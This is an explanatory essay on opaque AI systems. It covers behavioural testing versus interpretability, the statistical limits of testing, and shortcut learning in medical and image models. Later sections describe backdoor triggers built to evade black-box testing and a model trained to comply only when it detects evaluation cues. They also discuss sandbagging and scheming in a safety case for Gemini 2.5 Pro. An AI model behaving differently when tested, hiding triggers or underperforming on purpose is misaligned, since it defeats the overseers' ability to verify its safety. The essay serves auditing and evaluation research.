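# Opaque AI systems: testing what they output and understanding how they work

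## What makes an AI system a black box, and what an explanation of it could mean

People call an AI system a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how one leads to the other. The phrase comes from engineering, where it describes a device studied only through its inputs and outputs. This opacity matters most when the output decides something about a person. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) lists ways governments already use AI, including allocating healthcare and welfare, tracking undocumented migrants, and shaping decisions to detain people before trial. In a benefits office, the inputs might be a claimant's tax record and the dates on her forms, and the output might be a score that determines whether an inspector opens her file.

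An official who relies on that score can test the system by feeding in files and measuring what comes out, which is behavioural evaluation. Functional understanding, a more demanding aim, means knowing which internal computations produce an output, well enough to predict what the system would do in untested conditions. Much of the argument over opaque AI is about how far tests can replace this understanding.

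### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity that call for different remedies. The first is secrecy, where a company or agency knows how its system works but keeps the details to itself. A standard example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, whose maker treats the method as intellectual property. The second is a lack of technical literacy. Reading code is a specialist skill, so even a fully published program can still be opaque to the people it affects. The third is scale. Some models combine so many numbers in so many ways that the calculation does not break down into steps a person can follow.

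Disclosure removes the opacity caused by secrecy and partly addresses the opacity caused by illiteracy, since a claimant's lawyer can hire an expert to read whatever the agency publishes. The claimant herself still depends on that expert. Disclosure does very little about the opacity caused by scale. Developers of open-weight models put every internal number online for anyone to download, but neither they nor other specialists can read a procedure from the complete file.

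Lazar, who builds on Burrell, divides the problem of scale in two. A deployed product may be too complex for any one person to understand because it combines software, filters, databases and human reviewers. A learned model inside it may also be inscrutable in its own right, since it weighs relations among a huge number of variables and its output can jump where a person would expect a smooth change. The distinction helps a public body decide what to do about an opaque system. A benefits system that has grown over decades can be complex without containing any machine learning, and documenting it part by part would help, but documentation would not make an inscrutable model understandable. Lazar also expects complexity to keep growing, because a system can work without anyone understanding it and its owners can measure its performance from outputs alone.

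### Written rules and learned models

Suppose an office wants to find fraudulent claims. An official could write a rule that flags any claim missing more than a certain amount of the income listed in the tax record, and a programmer could code it. Anyone who doubts the rule can ask the official why she chose that amount, and she will have a reason, even if it is a bad one.

With machine learning, the staff instead collect past files with known outcomes and choose a general form for the model and a measure of error. The model's internal numbers, called parameters, start at arbitrary values. A training program runs a file through the model, compares the score with the known outcome, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands of files or, for a large language model, billions of pieces of text. When the error stops falling, the resulting parameters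 are the model. Nobody decided that the date on a form should count, or by how much. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

A learned model need not be opaque. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With a handful of inputs, a person can see from the weights whether each input raises or lowers the probability, and how strongly. This makes the model inherently interpretable. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, uses it as the typical example from credit scoring, but notes that even here the reader needs some expertise. A neural network computes many layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear function applied between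 layers. The effect of one input then depends on the values of the others, and a reader can't interpret any single weight on its own.

For models like that, people use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of the output produced afterwards by a separate method. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. In Górski's example of a refused loan, the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards the refusal, and he would have got the loan at 50 or younger. Unlike the weights of a logistic regression, a post-hoc explanation is not part of the model itself, so readers have to ask how closely it matches what the model computed. Researchers call this property faithfulness.

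### Two rules that flag the same fifty people

Suppose a benefits office tests two fraud-scoring rules on 1,000 old files. The income rule flags anyone whose tax record shows income missing from the claim. The filing rule flags anyone whose annual form arrived after the deadline. In these files, 50 people did both and nobody did only one, so the rules flag the same 50 files. Inspectors had earlier found fraud in 45 of those files and in 5 of the other 950, so each rule classifies 990 of the 1,000 files correctly. Because the rules agree on every file, no statistic about their outputs on these files can distinguish them, including overall accuracy, the rate of false alarms and a breakdown by age and district.

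The office then brings the deadline forward by a month. The next year's 1,000 claimants are as honest as the previous year's, but 250 innocent people who always filed in the final weeks are now late. The income rule flags 50 people, 45 of them correctly. The filing rule flags 300, but still only 45 correctly. Its accuracy drops from 99 per cent to 74, and the number of innocent people it flags rises from 5 to 255. Lateness was a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the test data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere.

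The test was run properly, and a larger sample from the same year would not have helped if late filing and undeclared income went together throughout that year. Barez and colleagues define the behavioural study of a model *f* as the study of pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) for inputs *x* in a finite test set *D*, which is a small part of the set *X* of all possible inputs. Two models that agree on every input in *D* can still differ on any other input in *X*. Matching outputs therefore do not identify the mechanism, which determines what the model does when the deadline moves.

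A different kind of test would have caught the problem in advance. The tester takes one of the 50 flagged files, changes only the filing date, to a day before the deadline, and runs the rule again. The flag disappears under the filing rule but remains under the income rule. This is still behavioural evaluation, because the tester looks only at inputs and outputs, but it explains something about why the file was flagged and supports a correct forecast of what a new deadline would do.

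How much it explains depends on which mechanisms were possible to begin with. Add two more invented rules, one that flags a file if either sign is present and one that requires both:

| Rule | Flags in the test | Flags after the new deadline | Flagged file, date changed to on time | Flagged file, income changed to declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 50 | 50 | stays flagged | flag disappears |
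| Late filing only | 50 | 300 | flag disappears | stays flagged |
| Either sign | 50 | 300 | stays flagged | stays flagged |
| Both signs | 50 | 50 | flag disappears | flag disappears |

A tester who changes one input at a time will find that the either-sign rule still raises the flag, and may wrongly conclude that it ignores both income and dates. The flag disappears only when the tester changes the two together. Each well-chosen query rules out some of the remaining candidate rules, so testing a system and explaining it differ in degree.

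Testers can't try every possible combination of inputs. Forty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a trillion combinations, and real systems take in far more information than that. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers must therefore rely on hunches about which inputs are worth trying, and that this choice biases their conclusions. The tester in the example thought of the filing date because the story had already mentioned it.

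### Four questions and the access they need

Casper and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of access an examiner may have. With black-box access, she can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, she can also inspect and alter the model's parameters and internal activity. Grey-box access lies between the two and might let her see, for instance, the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. Outside-the-box access covers documents about training and deployment, such as the training data, source code, design decisions and results of internal tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both, but access to documents is separate. An examiner can therefore have all of a model's parameters without any record of how they were produced. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics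 Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, however, count the training data as part of white-box access. Keeping the documents separate suits a public buyer better, because a supplier can provide them without providing the model.

What an examiner needs depends on which of four questions she is asking.

Black-box access is enough to measure how often the output is right, provided there is also a record of the correct answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for any informative audit, since queries give concrete evidence about the actual system and work regardless of what is inside. But if inspectors open only flagged files, the office never learns about the 5 frauds that both rules missed. In *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018) argue that good evidence that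 something works can sometimes be enough. For example, doctors prescribe certain drugs on solid proof that they work, without knowing how. They add that a proven intervention may still fail in a new setting, as the filing rule did.

An examiner can partly determine which inputs affected an output by changing them and rerunning the system. Black-box access is enough to run this test, but she must know what the inputs are, which usually requires documents. She must also distinguish an input's overall weight in the model from its effect on a particular decision. Górski describes a credit model that gives income half the weight across all applicants, but refuses one applicant because of her credit history. With white-box access, the examiner can also calculate how sensitive the output is to each input without trying the changes one by one.

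One kind of explanation describes the computation that took place inside the system. For an inherently interpretable model, a printed list of weights is enough. For a neural network, this is the task of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers intervene on the network's internal activity to see what causes what. They need white-box access to do this. Barez and colleagues consider such work necessary to show that a capability is absent, since tests can only show that one is present. They also describe it as costly and often incomplete, and how much an investigator gains from it in practice is disputed. The reasoning text that some language models produce before they answer is another output, not a view of the internal computation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes it among the things an evaluator may see with black-box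 access.

An explanation can also mean the reason that justifies a decision to the person affected, which a model's parameters don't provide. Preece and colleagues trace this distinction to the 1980s, when builders of AI software separated a user's request for a trace of the working ("How?") from a request for a rationale ("Why?"). Górski gives the example of a judge. The parties want the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not a record of the neurons that fired while she made up her mind. Lazar reaches a similar position from democratic theory. Citizens need to know what rule an agency applied, on what data and on whose authority, but he does not think they need a detailed account of how the model operates. Documents can provide most of this information. His example of what can go wrong is Robodebt, an automated scheme that sent thousands of Australians demands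 to repay benefits on the basis of averaged income. The government had no right to apply this rule, which was simple enough for anyone to follow once a lawsuit had revealed it.

Justifying a decision still depends on how the system computed it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation, meaning the main factors behind a decision, as one part of a justification, which must also show why the decision is right and just. While the invented office used the filing rule, it could have written to each of the first 50 people that their tax record showed undeclared income. That would have been true, and a fair ground for an inspection, but it would not have described why the system picked them. A year later, the office would have had no such ground to give the other 250.

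Few of the people who ask these questions have the access they need to answer them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant, bought from a supplier, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The supplier can check whether poisoned training data caused it. The firm has its own logs and its instructions to the assistant, but not the model's parameters. Public bodies that buy AI are usually in the same position. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the rest, with less confidence. A benefit claimant has the least access, since she sees only her own output and cannot rerun the system with a different date on her form.

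## What can be proved about the limits of testing

An office that buys an opaque system can still test it on as many old cases as it likes. Suppose staff draw 1,000 settled cases at random, and inspectors who know the right answers find no mistakes in the output. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the system fails on a fraction *p* of such cases, the chance of 1,000 correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. If the failure rate were higher, at least one mistake would appear in more than 95 per cent of tests this size. Statisticians therefore call 0.3 per cent the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate.

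If *n* independent cases produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30 patients in which nobody had the suspected side effect. It also advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect. Greater confidence in the same limit requires more cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* provides a formula for any confidence level, which gives a 99 per cent limit of about 4.6/*n*.

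If the office makes a million decisions a year, a limit of 0.3 per cent allows up to 3,000 failures. The true number may be far smaller, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to 30 failures in a million, the office would need 100,000 test cases without a failure, each with a correct answer on record.

All of this assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in operation. They add that a program's reliability depends on where it is used, since the same operating system fails far more often at some sites than at others. Similarly, the filing rule did well until the office moved its deadline. The test cases must also be independent. Ten slightly reworded copies of each of 100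 claims make 1,000 tests but provide little more information than the original 100.

### Failure rates of one in a billion

For some systems, even 30 failures in a million would be too many. An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that an aircraft met the requirement before it flew.

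They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about a program who watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so after a clean run of any length, the chance of another run as long is only one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the wait, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on those beliefs. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to end up with even odds of a million hours without failure must more or less believe that the program can achieve this before testing begins.

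Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early and programmers remove them, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that, by its 40th failure in testing, had run for about 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, that estimate had more than tripled, but the total running time had grown to about 70 times the new estimate.

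Systems that receive inputs rarely can be tested much faster than they run in use, an exception that matters for public offices. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test can hardly run faster than the flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A program that scores benefit files is much closer to this case than to an aircraft. However, someone must still decide whether each answer is right, and no office has a billion correctly decided files. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they acknowledge that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and whatever judges the answers can be trusted. They also reject the fixed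 numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. How much a test can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the money to collect it.

Methods that look inside a system have limits too. Butler and Finelli also studied methods that model a system's internal structure, such as having several teams write separate versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The reliability calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can establish that at such low failure rates without the same impossible amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain why independence is unlikely: an input that defeats one version is probably a hard one, and so more likely to defeat the others. They also considered mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining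 several kinds of evidence raised confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

The argument has since entered the debate over advanced AI. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) because it did badly on tests of stealth and situational awareness (roughly, knowing about its own circumstances and using that knowledge). In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) object that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate through black-box testing alone. In support,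 they cite recent papers by Bloomfield (one of the reviewers) and Rushby.

The strength of the objection depends on whether the aviation standard is the right one. DeepMind had not set a target failure rate or defined severe harm, so the reviewers wrote their own definition of severe harm, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. A reader who thinks a lower standard is enough can disregard the one-in-a-billion figure. The reviewers' complaint about independence is harder to dismiss, because nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted only about three distinct tests.

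### A trigger that tests seldom meet

The rule of three depends on test cases resembling future ones. In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how wrong a tester can be when the two differ. The model has a trigger, a condition on the input that switches its behaviour from safe to unsafe. Inputs that meet this condition appear with probability at most *e* in testing and at least *d* in use, where *d* is larger than *e*. On all other inputs, the model gives exactly the same outputs as a safe model. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, and *L* is the difference between the average loss on trigger inputs and the average loss on the rest. The tester draws *m* random cases from the test population, sees only the outputs, and must estimate the average loss in use.

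The proof compares this model with the safe one. A single random test can tell them apart only if it hits the trigger, which happens with probability at most *e*. The chance that all *m* tests miss is therefore at least (1 − *e*)ᵐ, and when they do, the tester sees the same outputs whichever model she has. Yet in use the average losses of the two models differ by at least *dL*. Since the outputs are the same, so is her estimate. If it lies below the midpoint between the two true values, it is off by more than *dL*/2 for the unsafe model. If it lies above, it is off by more than *dL*/2 for the safe one. When either model is equally likely, she is on the wrong side half the time. Multiplying the three factors gives an expected error, for the worse of the two models, of at least

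(*dL*/4) × (1 − *e*)ᵐ.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test case in 10,000 but in 30 per cent of cases in use, and that the model is always wrong when it appears and never otherwise. Then *e* is 0.0001, *d* is 0.3 and *L* is 1. With 1,000 tests, *dL*/4 is 0.075 and (1 − *e*)ᵐ is about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.068, or nearly seven percentage points. More tests do help:

| Random tests | 95% limit on the failure rate if all are clean | Chance of meeting the trigger at least once | Expected error about use is at least |
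|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% | 0.028 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% | 0.004 |

A tester needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the trigger at least once. This is the rule of three in reverse: 3 divided by 0.0001, the chance of the trigger appearing in any one test, is 30,000. With only 1,000 tests, the unsafe model passes every test about nine times in ten. The tester then correctly reports that the failure rate on cases like these is probably below 0.3 per cent, even though the office will get 30 per cent of its decisions wrong when it uses the model.

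This argument does not assume that the model is deceptive. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on a dataset with very little snow and sold to someone who drives in snow nearly every day. The filing rule is an extreme case in which *e* was zero, because nobody in the old files had filed late with all their income declared. The next year, such people raised the rule's error rate to 25 percentage points above the income rule's, which gives a minimum expected error of 0.0625 no matter how many of the old files the office had tested.

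The bound understates the difficulty of real testing in one respect. The proof has only two candidate models, and the loss of each in use is fixed in advance, so a tester who encounters the trigger once knows what the loss in use will be. A real tester who finds one failure in 30,000 cases knows only that some kind of case goes wrong. She still has to find out how common that kind of case will be when the system is in use, and she can't learn that from more tests on the original test population.

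### Choosing the questions, and looking inside

The bound of 0.068 applies to someone who draws cases at random. Srivastava has a separate theorem for testers who choose each query in light of earlier answers, as the tester who changed the filing date on a flagged file did. In this theorem, a hash function, a formula whose results look random, scatters the trigger across all possible inputs so that no answer gives a clue to where it lies. The minimum error is then (*eL*/4) × (1 − *me*), which is 0.0000225 with the same numbers.

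The figure is tiny because a trigger scattered evenly over all inputs is, on average, as rare in use as it is in testing. Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large error against a tester who chooses her queries. The model contains a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, and an input sets off the trigger only if its two halves match under that function. Someone with the key can produce such inputs at will, but a tester without it has almost no chance of finding one if she has ordinary computing power and cannot run the function herself. This describes sabotage by someone who also controls what the system receives in use. Srivastava says that these are worst-case constructions and do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. A shortcut like the filing date is much easier to find, at least for a tester who thinks of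 trying it.

Srivastava also claims that a tester with white-box access can get past these barriers by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads from the model's internal activity whether the trigger is on. The theorem gives a number of cases sufficient for a chosen precision, and this number grows as the probe gets worse. With a perfect probe, about 39,500 cases are enough to estimate the average loss to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

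But the comparison is uneven because Srivastava's definitions let only the white-box tester draw cases from deployment. If the black-box tester had the same cases and could judge the outputs, she could average the losses, and about 738 cases would be enough for the same precision by the standard inequality that Srivastava uses elsewhere in the paper. The white-box tester's advantage comes from seeing deployment cases, and the theorem does not show that looking inside the system adds anything.

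The theorem also assumes that the tester already knows how often the probe errs in each direction. In practice she would have to measure this on cases where she knows whether the trigger is present. The proof also contains a mistake, because the formula that corrects the loss estimates for the probe's errors leaves out how many cases the probe sorted into each group. Suppose the probe is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, and the trigger is present in 10 per cent of cases and causes harm in all of those and no others. The true average loss is 10 per cent, but the formula's estimate approaches about 1.2 per cent as the tester collects more cases. A better formula could presumably repair this, but as written the theorem is not good evidence for white-box access. There may be other evidence, since a person who reads the weights of a simple model can see that it relies on the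 filing date without waiting for the deadline to move.

The more useful number for a public office is 738. Staff could run a new system on a random sample of current claims without acting on its scores, and have inspectors settle each claim independently. This takes effort because inspectors must also check claims the system didn't flag, but it doesn't require access to the supplier's model. The test would not have caught the filing rule before the deadline changed, but it would have caught it quickly if staff had repeated it the following year.

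### When the test itself is the trigger

A model might also behave differently because something in the input marks it as a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of identifying what lies behind the outputs. The paper defines alignment as keeping to intended norms in every possible interaction, but a tester sees only some of those interactions. In its terms, two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under a set of tests if they give the same probabilities for everything the tester could observe. Tests verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

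Suppose one possible model always complies and another complies only when it detects signs of a test. If every test contains those signs, both models comply in every test, so good results may rule out other models but cannot distinguish these two. In Srivastava's terms, *e* is zero, and more tests of the same kind do not reduce the minimum error.

The result assumes that the tests are finite, that the tester sees only behaviour, that the model can pick up information correlated with being tested, and that the range of possible models includes one that exploits that information. Given these assumptions, the conclusion follows almost from the definitions alone, much as the two fraud rules had to look alike on files where they never disagreed. Santos-Grueiro makes no claim about the model's motive. A model that is merely fragile outside familiar test formats poses the same problem as one that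 adapts on purpose.

To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training to make one from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. It complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation but behaved differently when the prompt only implied that it was an evaluation. The experiment does not show how often models behave this way without being trained to, though other researchers have reported models that adapt to signs of evaluation.

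Testers can do the most about the assumption that the model can detect signs that it is being tested. If test cases look exactly like ordinary use, the model has nothing to react to and the argument no longer applies. This is fairly easy to achieve for a system that scores fixed fields on a form, where little except the date would distinguish an old file from a current one. A language model that reads free text has many more possible cues, and nobody can list them all. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification would then require information beyond inputs and outputs. It is reasonable to infer that outputs lack the necessary information, but the theorem doesn't establish that any available method of looking inside the model can supply it.

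### Claims that tests support well

All these limits concern claims that something will not happen, and tests are much better at showing that something can happen. If a model writes working malicious software once, it can do so, and the only remaining doubts are whether it succeeded by luck or because the answer was in its training data. More attempts and new problems can settle those doubts.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a successful one, because the model may lack a tool it would have in use, or may be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Barrett and colleagues therefore treat DeepMind's results as a lower bound on what Gemini 2.5 Pro can do. They found moderate support for the claim that it does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Sandbagging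 could not have explained a success on those tasks. Tests refute promises of safety in the same way. If a supplier says that a system never flags a complete and truthful claim, a single case in which it does so disproves the statement.

Tests can also measure how error rates differ between groups, if the office knows which population it cares about and can sample from it. Suppose it draws 2,000 honest claimants under 30 and 2,000 over 60 at random from its current register, and finds that the system wrongly flags 160 of the younger group and 80 of the older. The rates are 8 per cent and 4 per cent, and the usual margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, so younger honest claimants in that population face a clearly higher risk of a wrongful flag. This finding doesn't depend on how the model works. Even a hidden trigger would not invalidate it, because a trigger that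 is common among these claimants would be common in the sample too.

The sample from each group must be large enough, and a large overall total can hide a group with too few cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, applies the rule of three separately to age and gender subgroups. If 60 of the office's 1,000 clean cases came from claimants with a disability, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5 per cent for those claimants and 0.3 per cent for claimants as a whole.

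## Experiments on prediction models: shortcuts, and what a readable model costs in accuracy

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks predicted most accurately, but the researchers judged them too risky to try on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

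*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces that decision to a simpler model from the same project. The model was a set of if-then rules learned from patient records, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk. But hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the people who most needed to stay.

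Accuracy on held-out patients, whose records were not used in training, could not reveal this. Hospitals had given the asthmatics among them the same care, so they also tended to survive, and a low risk score for them counted as correct. Correcting the rule would probably have made the model do slightly worse on the test. The records showed how risky pneumonia was with the care each patient received, but the hospital needed to know how risky it would be without that care.

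The filing rule in the benefits office failed because the office moved a deadline. The pneumonia model's predictions for asthmatics were right because doctors sent those patients to intensive care, and using the model would have ended that practice. Running each model silently alongside current practice would have caught the filing rule within a year, but not the pneumonia error, because doctors would have kept sending asthmatics to intensive care and the scores would have kept looking good. A test at a second hospital with the same practice would also have missed the error. It would have shown up only in a trial where the scores decided who went home, and patients would have been harmed. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise care just to collect better data.

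The case also shows a limit of the comparison with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. The best evidence for such drugs comes from trials that assign the drug at random, so the result doesn't depend on which patients doctors already thought were in danger. Records of ordinary practice don't rule out that influence. The same problem could arise in any service where staff do more for people at greater risk. If social workers visit certain families every week and the children come to less harm as a result, a model trained on the files could learn to associate the warning signs that prompted the visits with lower risk.

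The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern because a cruder method had found it in the same data, but nobody showed that they had. The researchers could have checked by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and they knew several ways to repair a network that failed the check. They were more worried about patterns they had not thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to send them home. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern, but someone could see its weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive.

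In a later talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients that does extremely well on test data, and said that it would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. The 2015 study supports this concern. Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in one of the old datasets and kept the rest for testing. The model reproduced the asthma pattern, and also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more intensive care. The 1990s team had not recognised either of these further problems, although it had readable models of its own. Even with a readable model, someone with enough medical knowledge to recognise a suspicious term has to go through the terms one by one. Correcting a term also takes judgement,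 since the records cannot show how much asthma would raise the risk of a patient left at home.

### Shortcuts in photographs and X-rays

A shortcut in an image can be anywhere in the picture, whereas each column in a table of patient data has a meaning that a doctor can question. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older method that summarises local patterns of light and dark and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Both classified images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. They did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which is high when a model ranks the horse photographs ahead of the others, was 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 per cent for the older model.

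The researchers then computed heatmaps showing how much each part of a picture contributed to the score. The network relied mainly on the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector model often relied on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of one of these photographs, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

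Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions. It could not answer when it couldn't see the questioner's face.

The researchers found the tag by inspecting the model, without testing it at a new site. The collection had been in use for almost a decade, but ordinary scores could not expose the problem because the test photographs carried the same tags as the training photographs. The researchers used heatmaps to choose which part of the picture to edit, and the edits that confirmed the fault were themselves behavioural tests. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore go too far in taking this as clear evidence that analysing a model from observations does not work.

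Inspection can also miss shortcuts. The neural network had one of its own for aeroplanes. Its input had to be square, so the software padded the edges of each photograph, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky. People who looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object did not notice the shortcut. The researchers found it only when they used a program to group heatmaps with similar patterns. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

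Early in the pandemic, many groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 from a chest X-ray. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined inspection with tests on images from other hospitals. They trained neural networks in the same way on two datasets. The first resembled those in the published work, combining 408 positive images from journal figures and websites with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. In the second, they tried to avoid such a mismatch in sources by taking 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain.

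They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On new images from the dataset used in training, the networks scored above 0.99. When the researchers tested each network on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. The networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and about 60 per cent in the second.

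A fall like this can have causes other than a shortcut. Many positive images in the first dataset came from publications and probably showed obvious disease, while images from Spain could be labelled positive because of a laboratory test, even if the lungs looked normal. The researchers therefore repeated the test counting only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. It also remained with simpler models, including a logistic regression on 1,024 features taken from a neural network.

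Heatmaps then suggested that the networks were relying on the lungs in some images, but also on arrows, image corners, shoulders and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test the effect of the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between one positive and one negative image. The negative image's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. The positive image's probability fell only from nearly 100 per cent to 98.8 per cent, so other features also mattered. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's probability by as much, and only four raised the negative image's probability by more.

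In this study, testing at other hospitals revealed a problem, and inspection identified some of the causes. But testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in both datasets. If more men than women were infected in both places, a model could gain accuracy at a new hospital by recognising men. The researchers concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They inferred this from the size of the fall in performance and the existence of shortcuts that carry over, and did not measure how much each shortcut contributed.

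The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the three worked, reported that *Nature Machine Intelligence* had published the finished study. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) tested published models on images from several hospitals and supports a similar conclusion. Its results contradicted the AUCs above 0.90 that many of the original papers had reported.

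Someone could have predicted part of the problem from a description of the first dataset, without access to the models. Every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut.

Researchers can also test the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used models that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Such a result rules out only the properties tested. One of the three curated datasets, BIMCV, had supplied the positive images for the second dataset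 of DeGrave and colleagues, where combining them with negatives from another collection created new differences that a model could exploit.

Shortcut learning remained a problem after the pandemic models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) calls it a major reason why few radiology models were fit for clinical use, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested leading general-purpose AI models on medical questions that came with images. The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the images, so a correct answer on such a question is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

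### Many models with the same score

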